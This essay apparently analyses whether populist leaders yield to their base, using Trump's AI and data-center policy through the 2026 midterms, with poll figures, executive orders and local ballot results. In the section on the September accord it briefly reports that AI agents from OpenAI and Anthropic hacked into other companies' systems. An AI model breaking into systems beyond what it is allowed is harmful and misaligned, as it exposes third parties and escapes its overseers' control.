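About 45,000 dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, agreed with employers to raise pay by 62% over six years and postpone the dispute over automation, chiefly of cranes, until January 15, 2025.

On December 12, 2024, President-elect Trump met Harold Daggett, the head of the dockworkers' union, and took the union's side. Trump wrote that he knew "just about everything there is to know" about automation, and that the harm it did to workers far outweighed the money it saved. He also complained that the companies pressing for it were foreign. The union and port employers reached an agreement on January 8, and union members approved it in February. The contract kept a ban on full automation and required employers to add jobs when they introduced some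 kinds of semi-automated equipment.

This is the only one of the four episodes that involves machines replacing workers, but it is a poor guide to what Trump would do about AI. He had not been promoting automated ports, so he was not giving way to anybody when he chose a side in the dispute.

The dockworkers were also not clearly among his core supporters. Their union had not endorsed a candidate in 2024, and many of its local branches have mostly Black members, while Black voters heavily favor Democrats. He wanted to win over union workers in general.

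He gave up almost nothing by taking the union's side. The employers included large foreign shipping lines such as Maersk of Denmark and MSC of Switzerland, and any higher costs would have been spread thinly across American importers and shoppers. He also needed nothing from Congress. The following month he welcomed the heads of technology companies to the White House to announce investment in AI data centers, and few people seem to have held the contradiction against him.

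The episode shows that Trump is willing to attack a labor-saving technology in the name of workers. It is weaker evidence of whether he would do so when the machines belong to American companies that he has praised and that have supported him.

### Orbán's internet tax

On October 21, 2014, the government of Hungarian Prime Minister Viktor Orbán proposed a tax of 150 forints, about 60 American cents, on each gigabyte of internet traffic. His party, Fidesz, soon offered to cap it at 700 forints a month for each household subscription, but at least 10,000 people demonstrated in Budapest on October 26, and some threw old computer parts at the party's headquarters. Tens of thousands came to a second demonstration two days later. On October 31 Orbán said on the radio that the government could not introduce the tax in its current form. He promised a public consultation, and he never brought the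 tax back.

Most of the protesters were not Orbán's core supporters. Many were young people from Budapest, where Fidesz was weaker than in the countryside, and the man who started the Facebook group behind the protests had belonged to the opposition Socialist Party. But Fidesz voters would have had to pay the tax too, and many of them opposed it. Orbán could usually dismiss a demonstration in the capital as the work of liberals, but that was harder to do when his own voters had the same complaint.

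Orbán was under no immediate electoral pressure when he gave way after only ten days. Fidesz had won a national election in April and local elections on October 12, and the next national election was not due until 2018.

A better explanation may be that the government had little to lose by giving way. It expected the tax to raise about 20 billion forints a year, roughly 0.1% of public spending, and nobody outside the finance ministry had much reason to fight for it. Fidesz still lost ground in the polls that autumn, and a by-election defeat in February 2015 ended its two-thirds majority in parliament. As when Merkel lost Baden-Württemberg, retreating quickly did not win voters back right away.

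### Modi's farm laws

In September 2020 India's parliament passed three laws that Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government had drafted to open farming to private business. The laws let traders buy crops outside the markets that state governments regulate, set rules for contracts between farmers and companies, and loosened limits on hoarding food. Farmers, especially in the northern states of Punjab and Haryana, feared that the government would eventually stop buying their wheat and rice at guaranteed prices.

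Tens of thousands of farmers camped on the roads into Delhi from late November 2020 to protest the Modi government's new farm laws. In January 2021 the Supreme Court suspended the laws, and the government offered to keep them on hold for 18 months. The farmers refused and stayed. On November 19, 2021, Modi announced on television that he would repeal the laws, and parliament did so ten days later. Elections in Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and three other states were due in February and March 2022.

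Most of the protesters were not core supporters of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Many were Sikh farmers from Punjab, where the party has always been weak, and opposition from Punjab alone would probably not have made him give way. But the protest also spread to Jat farmers, members of a large landowning community in Haryana and western Uttar Pradesh, many of whom had voted for the BJP in recent elections. The party governed Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state.

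Modi held out for a year and gave way about three months before the voting began. Despite his popularity and a long campaign for the laws, his government had not convinced the farmers. They knew their own business better than a politician did and believed their income was at stake, and one would expect a leader's cues to work least well in that situation.

Modi gave up more by repealing the farm laws than Orbán had by yielding. He lost a major economic reform and some of his reputation for never backing down. He said he had failed to convince some farmers of the laws' benefits, but not that the laws were wrong. The immediate loss was smaller than it looked, because the court had already suspended the laws and the old system was still operating. In the state elections that followed, the BJP kept Uttar Pradesh with 255 of 403 seats but won only 2 of 117 in Punjab. Nobody can say how many of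 its Uttar Pradesh seats it owed to the repeal.

### When cues fail

Supporters constrained their leader most directly over vaccines. Modi seems to have worried about voters on the edge of his coalition, and Orbán faced a protest that his opponents led but his own supporters had reasons to sympathize with. A leader who also needs other votes may therefore give way even if his most committed supporters stay with him.

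The objections that moved the leaders, or that Trump endorsed at the ports, concerned an injection, an internet bill, the price of a crop and a job on the docks, all things people would experience themselves, while Barber and Pope mostly asked for opinions on national policy. Supporters plausibly take cues from their leader on matters they know about from politics, and resist those cues on matters they know firsthand. Four hand-picked cases can only suggest this rule, and vaccination shows that the distinction isn't sharp, since many people formed their view of the vaccines from the media rather than from experience.

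If the rule is right, most Republicans would be open to Trump's cues on AI, because they don't yet feel it threatens their own jobs. They would be less open to his cues about a data center near their homes.

### What Republicans thought of Trump and AI in September 2026

On September 19, 2026, Trump listed the campaign against AI among the hoaxes of the "Radical Left" (Stan 2026, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*). By blaming Democrats for the opposition, he gave Republicans a strong cue to support AI for reasons unrelated to its merits. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler 2026) lists AI with the Iran war and tariffs as subjects on which he was at odds with voters.

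A few days before that post, 42% of Republicans were not sure whether they approved of his handling of AI policy, while 40% approved and 18% disapproved, according to *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16. The published results don't name the polling firm, so they deserve less weight than a poll with a known method. The Republican figures also rest on only part of the sample. If a third of the respondents were Republicans, the margin of error for those figures would be above five points.

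Of the same Republicans, 77% approved of the job Trump was doing overall and 23% disapproved. Support for him on AI was 37 points lower, but disapproval was lower too, so the whole gap came from people who were undecided.

Many may have had no reason to be angry with him because they didn't know they disagreed. In that poll, 73% of Republicans said safety should come before innovation in AI, and 18% put innovation first. Asked about Trump's priority, only 42% said innovation, while 28% said safety and 30% were not sure.

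The two accounts differ on what will happen as these people learn where Trump stands. Lenz's evidence suggests that many of them will decide innovation matters more than they had thought. If the base constrains the leader, the 42% who are unsure will become critics, and Trump will start talking more about safety.

Republicans are less undecided about data centers, and less favorable toward them. Stan describes a New York Times and Siena College poll of 1,503 likely voters in which 47% of Republicans opposed building data centers to power AI. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), a national survey of 1,000 people published on September 14, found that Republicans opposed a data center in their own community by 52% to 18%. Among the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement, the margin was 42% to 25%.

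Trump's most devoted supporters opposed a local data center by a smaller margin, as they would if they were taking cues from him, though they may have been friendlier to business and construction to begin with. They still opposed one on balance, even though Trump had been defending data centers since at least August.

People's reasons help explain why he had not persuaded them. When the UMass researchers asked respondents to explain their views in their own words, about 28% of the answers mentioned the environment or natural resources, 15% land use and local disruption, and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. This supports the view that opposition to data centers is mostly not a protest against AI itself. The opposition rests on concerns like water, farmland and electricity prices, which people think they can judge for themselves.

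### Did Republicans warm to AI after Trump defended it?

Navigator Research asked the same question about AI before and after Trump's "hoax" posts and his summit with technology executives, so its surveys can show whether Republican opinion changed. In December 2025, 55% of Republicans were favorable and 38% unfavorable. They were evenly divided in September 2026 and clearly favorable by October 1 to 5, after the posts and the summit.

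Republicans became more favorable toward AI after Trump defended it. Their net favorability, the favorable share minus the unfavorable share, rose 16 points to +15, but this only returned it to about its December level. Trump may have repaired damage from the warnings that AI executives issued in September, or the effect of those warnings may have worn off on its own.

Non-Republicans warmed to AI as well. Net favorability rose by 16 points among Republicans and 10 points among all Americans. If Republicans made up two-fifths of the sample, everyone else must have moved by about 6 or 7 points. Trump's praise is unlikely to have made Democrats like AI more. On this rough calculation, his influence might explain the extra 9 or 10 points among Republicans, but hardly all 16.

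Even that is uncertain. With 400 Republicans in each survey, sampling error alone could shift measured net favorability by about 13 points. Trump's cue also couldn't have influenced people who missed it. He signed an order at the summit to rename AI "Super Intelligence", and 59% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about it.

Nor did warmer feelings about AI bring general approval of Trump's handling of it, which stood at only 33% in the October survey.

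### Why polls from different firms don't make a trend

Polls from different firms are not a reliable measure of change over time. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026), published on September 15, reported that a New York Times and Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge as the party voters trusted on AI. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that registered voters preferred the Democrats on AI by 42% to 29%. The difference between these polls is not enough to conclude that Trump's defense of AI had badly hurt his party.

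The difference probably comes more from the firms' methods. Siena reported on likely voters and Quinnipiac on registered voters, a broader group. Question wording also matters, especially when so many people are undecided. In Quinnipiac's survey, 29% saw no difference between the parties or gave no opinion, while 44% in Navigator's chose neither party. Pollsters who push undecided people to choose will get a different balance from those who let them abstain.

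In UMass Poll's September survey, 57% of Americans said Trump had handled AI poorly and 23% said he had handled it well. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters in November found 56% disapproving and 26% approving, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. Because the two polls asked different questions of different groups, their similar results don't show that his defense of AI had no effect.

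Comparing polls from the same firm is safer. UMass Poll found that the share saying he had handled AI poorly had risen seven points since March, which is some evidence that he was losing ground before his September posts, at least among the public as a whole.

A panel survey like the ones Lenz used could show whether individuals changed their minds, which repeated polls of different people can't. Researchers would interview the same Republicans before and after they learned that Trump opposes strict rules for AI, then check whether they had changed their opinion of AI, their opinion of Trump, or neither.

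Such a survey would measure Trump's influence only while AI remains a question of policy. If AI caused mass layoffs, voters would also judge his performance, and Lenz found that they are much less forgiving of poor performance than of policy disagreements. Party loyalty would still give him some protection, because Americans tend to think the economy is doing better when their own party holds the White House. That protection would be weakest among supporters who had lost their own jobs, since they would know from experience how the economy was doing.

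## How did Trump respond to opposition to AI in 2025 and 2026?

Trump promoted AI throughout 2025 and 2026 but changed what he asked of AI companies. His government made concessions on electricity bills and child safety, which voters and Republican politicians had complained about. The government also took more control over advanced models, citing national security. It offered people worried about their jobs little more than training and research. Some of the best-known figures in his movement opposed his AI policy, and in 2025 Congress twice refused to enact it.

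### The Senate removes the ban on state AI laws (July 2025)

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's main tax and budget bill. The ban was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also backed it. Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, coordinated Trump's policy on AI and cryptocurrency.

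Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban, Inside Privacy reported. A few Republican senators also opposed it, arguing that it would endanger jobs, infringe on states' rights and let deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI) spread, according to The Markup (2025).

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee mainly wanted to protect state laws on child safety and consumer privacy. She reached a deal with Ted Cruz of Texas, the main Senate sponsor of the ban on state AI laws, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws. The deal collapsed during the final night of voting, and on July 1 the Senate removed the ban by 99 to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove the ban after the deal failed.

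The vote was a defeat for Trump's advisers, but Trump himself had not conceded. He signed the bill without the ban three days later. Later that month, his administration published an AI Action Plan that pursued the same aim another way, by proposing to keep federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws.

### Bannon, Hawley and Humans First

The Republicans who disagreed with Trump about AI had different reasons. Governors mostly defended states' right to make their own laws, and Blackburn wanted to protect children. Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also talked about jobs.

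Niquette and Cook (2025) wrote in *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried* that by November 2025 Bannon had "all but declared war on AI". In a podcast episode that month, he told listeners that the people behind AI wanted their labor only until robots were ready and would then "toss you aside like trash". Hawley had a similar worry, and with the Democratic senator Mark Warner he proposed a bill requiring large employers to report to the Department of Labor any layoffs caused by AI. With another Democrat, he had also proposed a ban on AI companions for minors.

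In 2026 the opposition gained an advocacy group, Humans First. Its chair, Amy Kremer, once led part of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the early 2010s, and helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. She took up AI after hearing about protests against data centers, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, which summarizes Washington Post reporting. Her group planned rallies against data centers in five states.

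Humans First began as a coalition of left and right, but its organizers separated the two sides after concluding that each needed its own political language and strategy. Sacks called the group "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language".

Neither Bannon nor Kremer blamed Trump. In December 2025 Bannon accused Sacks of misleading the president. Kremer said her campaign was "really not about President Trump" but about lawmakers failing to do their job, and she directed her anger at technology billionaires. Their followers could therefore oppose his AI policy and still vote for him, which made it less politically risky for him to ignore them. It would also be easier for him to change course, because he could blame an adviser for the old policy.

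### The order against state laws (December 2025)

In November 2025 Trump publicly backed a ban on state AI laws, and the White House drafted an executive order against them. A draft leaked on November 20, and the White House apparently paused work on it while Congress considered a ban again, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Congress declined to include the ban in the annual defense bill despite intense pressure from Trump and the industry. Trump signed the order on December 11.

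In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump tried to do by executive order what Congress had refused to do by law. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with federal policy. He told the commerce secretary to list the most "onerous" state laws within 90 days and to withhold some broadband funding from the states on the list. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so its effect depends on the lawsuits and the withheld funding.

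Critics got the order changed. The leaked draft put no limits on the national law that Trump's advisers were to propose to Congress. The signed version bars them from proposing to override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or state governments' own use of AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noted that the White House had delayed and revised the order amid opposition that included Republican lawmakers.

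Trump's populist allies wanted more, and that week they sent the White House two drafts of their own. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) called the attempt a failure. Raw Story, however, credits the backlash among Trump's base with forcing the White House to revise the order. Both accounts could be right if the White House added the exemptions to calm Republican lawmakers and governors, while Bannon's side had hoped for a different order altogether. The public record doesn't show whose objection had the most influence.

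The exemptions also limit only the proposed national law, not the lawsuits or the funding conditions. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, expected officials to apply them to everything anyway. She argued that suing a state over a child-protection law would look terrible, and that the government had too few staff to challenge every state AI law. Sacks said much the same about child safety, according to Fenwick's *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*.

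Under the six-way classification, the order as a whole did the opposite of leaving the decision to local government. Its child-safety exemption was a concession, and its data center exemption left decisions about data centers to the states.

The order included no exemption for laws that protect workers, although jobs were among the reasons Republican senators had given in July. The only state law Trump criticized in it, a Colorado ban on algorithmic discrimination, covers hiring among other things. He also told officials to look for state laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. A state law requiring layoff reports like Hawley's might have been open to that challenge.

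That month, a White House official denied that AI would replace American workers, telling Niquette and Cook that it would help them and create more jobs. The Department of Labor pointed to its spending on skills training.

### Electricity bills and a softer tone (January to March 2026)

Republicans had already begun to lose votes over electricity prices. In November 2025 Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey after promising to protect households from price rises caused by data centers. One Trump adviser told Niquette and Cook that, among leading Republicans, governors were the most worried about a backlash, and that the concern was more about electricity bills than office jobs.

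On January 12, 2026, Trump wrote that data centers were key to the AI boom but that the companies building them must "pay their own way", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Tech Giants Must Bear Cost of Data Center Electricity* (2026). Virginia Business connected the change of tone to opposition from people living near data centers, many of them in areas that otherwise supported him.

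Four days later he called for an emergency electricity auction to make technology firms pay for the new power they needed. The firms had little reason to object. They had been trying to get power from every available source (Ma and Tang 2026, *Trump says he'll make tech firms pay for power. They'd love to*), and a shortage of electricity was a bigger problem for them than its price.

On March 4 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) records. The terms appear in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026):

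- The companies will build, bring or buy enough new generation to cover what their data centers use.
- They will pay for all the new power lines and other delivery equipment the data centers need.
- They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and pay them whether or not they use the electricity.

If the companies kept to the last term, they would bear the financial risk of an abandoned data center instead of households. But the pledge is voluntary, and Trump's proclamation set no penalty for breaking it.

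*Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reports that energy market experts doubted the pledge would protect households. One reason for doubt is that a data center buying power on a shared market can raise the price for everyone, even if it pays its own bill in full.

The White House released its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on March 20. This set of recommendations to Congress was also the fullest statement of what Trump was ready to concede. Under the framework, Congress would require AI services that minors are likely to use to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It would also make sure that data centers don't raise household electricity bills. States would keep their zoning powers, including the power to decide where data centers go.

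Trump's framework made concessions on children and electricity bills, and it let states decide where data centers are built. In return, it called for Congress to override state laws that place "undue burdens" on AI, bar states from regulating AI development, and create no new federal agency to regulate it. Except on these three issues, Trump wanted what he had wanted in 2025.

City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, saw the framework as a more conciliatory turn that the backlash had forced. It noted that legislators in more than 11 states, including Republican-run Oklahoma and South Dakota, were debating moratoriums on data centers. It judged the framework far too late and urged the White House to start persuading voters. But the turn had begun earlier, since the December order already contained the exemptions for child safety and data centers. The March framework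 mainly added the promise about bills, which Trump had been making since January.

When it announced the framework, the White House acknowledged that some Americans felt uncertain about AI, and gave their children's wellbeing and their electricity bills as examples, but not jobs. On work, it asked Congress to add AI training to existing education and apprenticeship programs by "non-regulatory methods", to study how AI is changing the tasks people do, and to support AI programs at public universities. Retraining was the most popular remedy in the 2023 survey that *Foreign Affairs* described, so proposing training may have been good politics. But the training is for people who will use AI, and the framework contains no payment or service specifically for people who lose their jobs to it, so these proposals hardly count as compensation.

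One recommendation could have weakened protection for workers. The White House wanted to stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. Since employers can generally lay off staff lawfully, a state law against replacing workers with software might have been invalid under the framework.

### Testing and export controls (June 2026)

In May 2026 the White House prepared an order on testing the most advanced models before release. Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders wrote to Trump urging him to sign it and asking for more oversight of "potentially dangerous" models, according to Gizmodo. Sacks, by then a former White House official, and other technology figures lobbied against it. Trump was due to sign on May 21 but postponed, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing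 AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other industry leaders. Trump said he worried that the policy could make America lose its technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

He signed a reduced version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. Intelligence and security agencies were to develop a secret test of how well AI models can hack, and to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in the draft. Participation was voluntary, and Trump disclaimed any power to require a license.

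Kremer claimed the order as a victory, and she was partly right, since Trump could have dropped the idea after Sacks intervened. Trump conceded something to the part of his movement that wanted oversight, but less than the letter had asked for. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* disputed that the order was a shift, arguing that Trump prefers to govern through broad personal discretion and that the order continued this habit. The order contains nothing about jobs, electricity or children.

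On June 12, ten days after the government disclaimed licensing requirements, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Anthropic withdrew the models. The department relaxed the controls at the end of June, and on July 1 Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide.

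This restriction was the only time in this period that Trump's government forced an AI company to stop offering a product. But it is poor evidence that voters can turn a populist against AI, because neither the official reason nor the suspected one was public anger about the technology. The government cited security. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected another motive, the government's feud with Anthropic, which had lasted almost a year. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models without safeguards against autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the government had responded by calling the company a risk to its supply chain.

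Officials continued to intervene in individual cases without publishing general rules, which Axios' *AI+ Government* called a "shadow AI policy". In early August they finished the testing framework and kept it secret. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework was voluntary in name only. The secrecy is evidence against an electoral motive, because a government that wanted credit from worried voters would have publicized its rules.

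### The campaign (August to October 2026)

With congressional elections due on November 3, Trump first attacked opponents of data centers, writing in August that communities that rejected the centers risked becoming "backwards and poor". In September he wrote the "Golden Goose" and "hoax" posts. He also claimed that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, as Roytburg reported, and that China would gain most from any slowdown. These posts combined denial with blame for critics, Democrats and China.

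Other Republicans looked for a position between Trump's and the voters'. Vance suggested that data centers should put power back into the grid. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said they should supply their own power and stay away from places where local people didn't want them. Jon Husted, a senator in a close race in Ohio, tried to pass a bill telling state regulators to consider making technology companies pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need, but Democrats blocked it. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Desperate Data Center Pivot* describes months in which candidates like Husted wanted Trump to change his position and he refused. Feigenbaum and Hall found a similar pattern in votes on trade.

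On September 29 Trump met the heads of the main AI companies and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intend. They also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking into others. The one-page agreement calls for four layers of controls, including supervision by independent board members.

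Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but legally the companies would be policing themselves. The text leaves room for future laws. Amodei, whom Trump had attacked by name two weeks earlier, signed it and called it only "a start". Sacks presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety.

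The accord was a concession to fears about safety, but it is weak evidence that Trump yielded to the public, because other pressures could also have produced it. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also recently reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and some heads of AI companies had asked for stronger safety measures.

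Trump still defended data centers that day. When reporters asked whether his support for them might hurt Republicans in November, he said the companies would make communities "happy" with "massive contributions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Three weeks later, on October 21, with the election less than two weeks away, Trump wrote that large new data centers "are mandated by me to make their own electricity" and to give or sell any surplus to the local community or the grid. He suggested that companies could make data centers popular by paying "dividends" to communities or residents. The same month he urged them to "MAKE DEALS, and get them built!!!"

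In his social media post, Trump made a concession on electricity and proposed compensation. The post went further than the March pledge, which had let companies buy their power. But it was not a regulation, and Trump left the dividends up to the companies. By telling them to negotiate, he also accepted that a community could refuse, though in August he had treated refusal as foolish.

Payments of this kind don't always win consent. Lordstown, an Ohio village that has lost many factory jobs, had already received such an offer from a company planning a $3.6 billion data center. Niquette and Cook report that the company promised $10.8 million for water infrastructure, contributions to a community fund and 120 permanent jobs averaging more than $84 an hour. The village council still tried to block large data centers. Its president said 120 jobs didn't justify giving up so much industrial land,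 and a retired resident told the council that he couldn't afford a bigger electricity or water bill.

### After the election

Technology shares fell sharply on November 5, after Democrats won the midterms. Trump blamed the Democrats' victory and reminded Americans that their retirement savings had shrunk. On November 6 he declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)", his name for AI, and wrote that only foolish leaders would refuse the wealth it brings.

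Mollman (2026), in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*, reasonably took the post as a sign that Trump was not retreating. But according to Porter (2026), in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders*, Trump also wrote that he would work with the "many States" that want to become rich from AI. He insulted the states that refuse but did not threaten to overrule them. The post was mostly denial, and it fits his written position since December 2025 that states decide where data centers go.

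On December 3 the White House announced deadlines for the September accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. This further concession on safety came a month after the election, with no votes to win in the near term, so Trump's government was probably not acting only to please voters.

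### Did he give way?

The table lists the main steps that Trump and his government took, and whether the government could force companies to comply.

| Date | Step | Complaint or risk | Response | Enforceable on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Exemptions in the order on state laws | Child safety, data centers | Concession, local decision | No, they limit only what the White House proposes |
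| March 2026 | Ratepayer pledge | Electricity bills | Concession | No, voluntary |
| March 2026 | National framework | Children, bills, siting | Concession, local decision | No, recommendations to Congress |
| June 2 | Testing of advanced models | Hacking | Concession | Not formally |
| June 12 | Export license for Anthropic's models | National security | Restriction | Yes |
| August and September | Posts against critics | Data centers, safety | Denial, blame | Not applicable |
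| September 29 | Accord with AI companies | Safety, hacking | Concession | No, voluntary |
| October 21 | Post on power and "dividends" | Bills, local benefits | Concession, proposed compensation | No |
| November 6 | "100% in favor" | Data centers | Denial | Not applicable |
| December 3 | Audit deadlines | Safety | Concession | No, voluntary |

Trump continued to support AI throughout. He sought to override state AI laws in December 2025 and again in March 2026, and when he asked companies to pay for their power, he praised AI in the same posts. The only real restriction applied to one company and lasted less than three weeks.

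Opposition to AI won some concessions. Trump supported a broad ban on state AI laws in 2025, but in 2026 he accepted that states could protect children and decide where data centers go. The exemption for siting may be his most important concession, because companies can train models under almost any child-safety law but can't train them without data centers. The companies also made commitments about power and audits that they hadn't made in early 2025.

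It is harder to tell how much the commitments cost. JPMorgan analysts expected the big technology companies to invest more than $500 billion in 2026, and firms with that much to spend can afford to pay for electricity if it gets their data centers built sooner. The December exemptions and the October post are better evidence that Trump gave way. In both cases Republican politicians had asked for a change, and he first resisted or ignored them, then gave them less than they wanted.

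Security concerns explain the June steps better than public opinion does. Voters had no part in the dispute with Anthropic, and few could have followed a secret testing program. The September accord is a mixed case, because public worry, hacking incidents and the wishes of some AI companies could all have contributed to it. Counting every new rule as a response to the backlash would therefore overstate the backlash's effect.

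The evidence that the public influenced Trump is strongest on electricity, where each of his moves followed either an election loss or a warning from Republicans at risk of losing. On child safety he probably had less to concede, since few politicians in either party would defend AI companies against state laws that protect children.

Trump's government did almost nothing to protect jobs, although most Americans expected AI to destroy them. Electricity was easier to address, because Trump could ask companies to pay for power they were already eager to buy. No comparable remedy exists for jobs, because a company that promised not to replace workers would give up one of its reasons for buying AI.

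Organized demands about jobs were also mild. Many were requests for information, such as Hawley's bill on layoff reports. In December 2025 Valerie Foushee, a Democratic representative from North Carolina, asked 14 large companies how many of that year's layoffs were due to AI. A promise to study the question was about as modest as these demands. Trump had been more willing to act for the dockworkers in 2024, but they had a union, a contract under negotiation and employers he was happy to attack.

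## Did the 2026 US midterms punish support for AI, and who changed position?

On November 3, 2026, the Republicans lost control of Congress and at least five governorships, including those of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). The same day, voters backed limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These local votes are strong evidence that people don't want data centers near their homes. It is much less certain that Republicans lost seats because they supported AI, although Trump had defended data centers throughout the campaign. The election also hardly tested how people would vote if AI took their jobs.

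### Why opposition gathered around data centers

Most complaints about data centers concern their effects on people nearby. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that in a national survey on October 29 by the polling firm TrueDot.ai, the most common worry was higher electricity bills (23%), ahead of harms from AI itself (15%), strain on the grid (15%) and water use (13%). A University of Houston poll found that 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bill. About 80% of people who had lived in the same home for three years told Consumer Reports that their bills had already gone up.

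Water mattered most in dry places. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, told the Associated Press that ranchers everywhere feared for their dwindling water supplies. Voters also object to the land data centers take up and the noise of their cooling systems and generators, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

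Electricity bills may not be the strongest objection to data centers. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes an April Harvard poll in which many Americans cared more about how a data center would affect life in their community than about electricity prices. Both results can be right, since a person may name electricity bills when a pollster asks about worries and still mainly dislike the idea of living next to a data center.

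When jobs came up, the complaint was mostly that data centers create so few. The data center planned for Lordstown, Ohio, would have created one permanent job for every $30 million invested. In focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, participants called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

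Many people who oppose a local data center accept continued AI development. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation, and 27% wanted a pause. Yet only 29% of MAGA supporters would support a data center within ten miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one.

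Dislike of AI probably adds to opposition to data centers. In May 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters about a new data center in their community, describing it as a facility behind high-speed internet, telehealth, streaming and smartphones. 49% were in favor and 40% were opposed. The same month, seven in ten Americans told Gallup they opposed an AI data center in their area. Part of the gap must come from Napolitan's flattering description, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the word "AI". Buchanan found that this kind of description didn't persuade everyone. When he explained that data centers power satellite navigation and Netflix, some participants replied that those services already worked fine.

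Fear of losing work to AI was present in the campaign, but there was no strong policy response to it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates in several states, met young union members in Michigan who worried that they would spend years learning a trade, and go into debt for it, only for AI to shut them out. Asked what policymakers could offer them, he admitted that nobody had a strong set of answers. He mentioned training and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but said it was hard to tell when automation had caused a layoff.

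The midterms are imperfect evidence of how voters would respond to AI job loss. Unemployment was about 4%, so voters were reacting to a much smaller harm than the one Amodei has forecast, and a wave of layoffs could produce a far stronger response. But the response could also be weaker, because people who lose jobs to AI would have no way to act on their anger comparable to a town's power to refuse a data center.

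### What voters decided on local ballots

Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including 17 full or partial bans, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They also rejected 13 measures that would have helped data centers. The side favoring limits lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. That side had also won each of six local votes earlier in the year.

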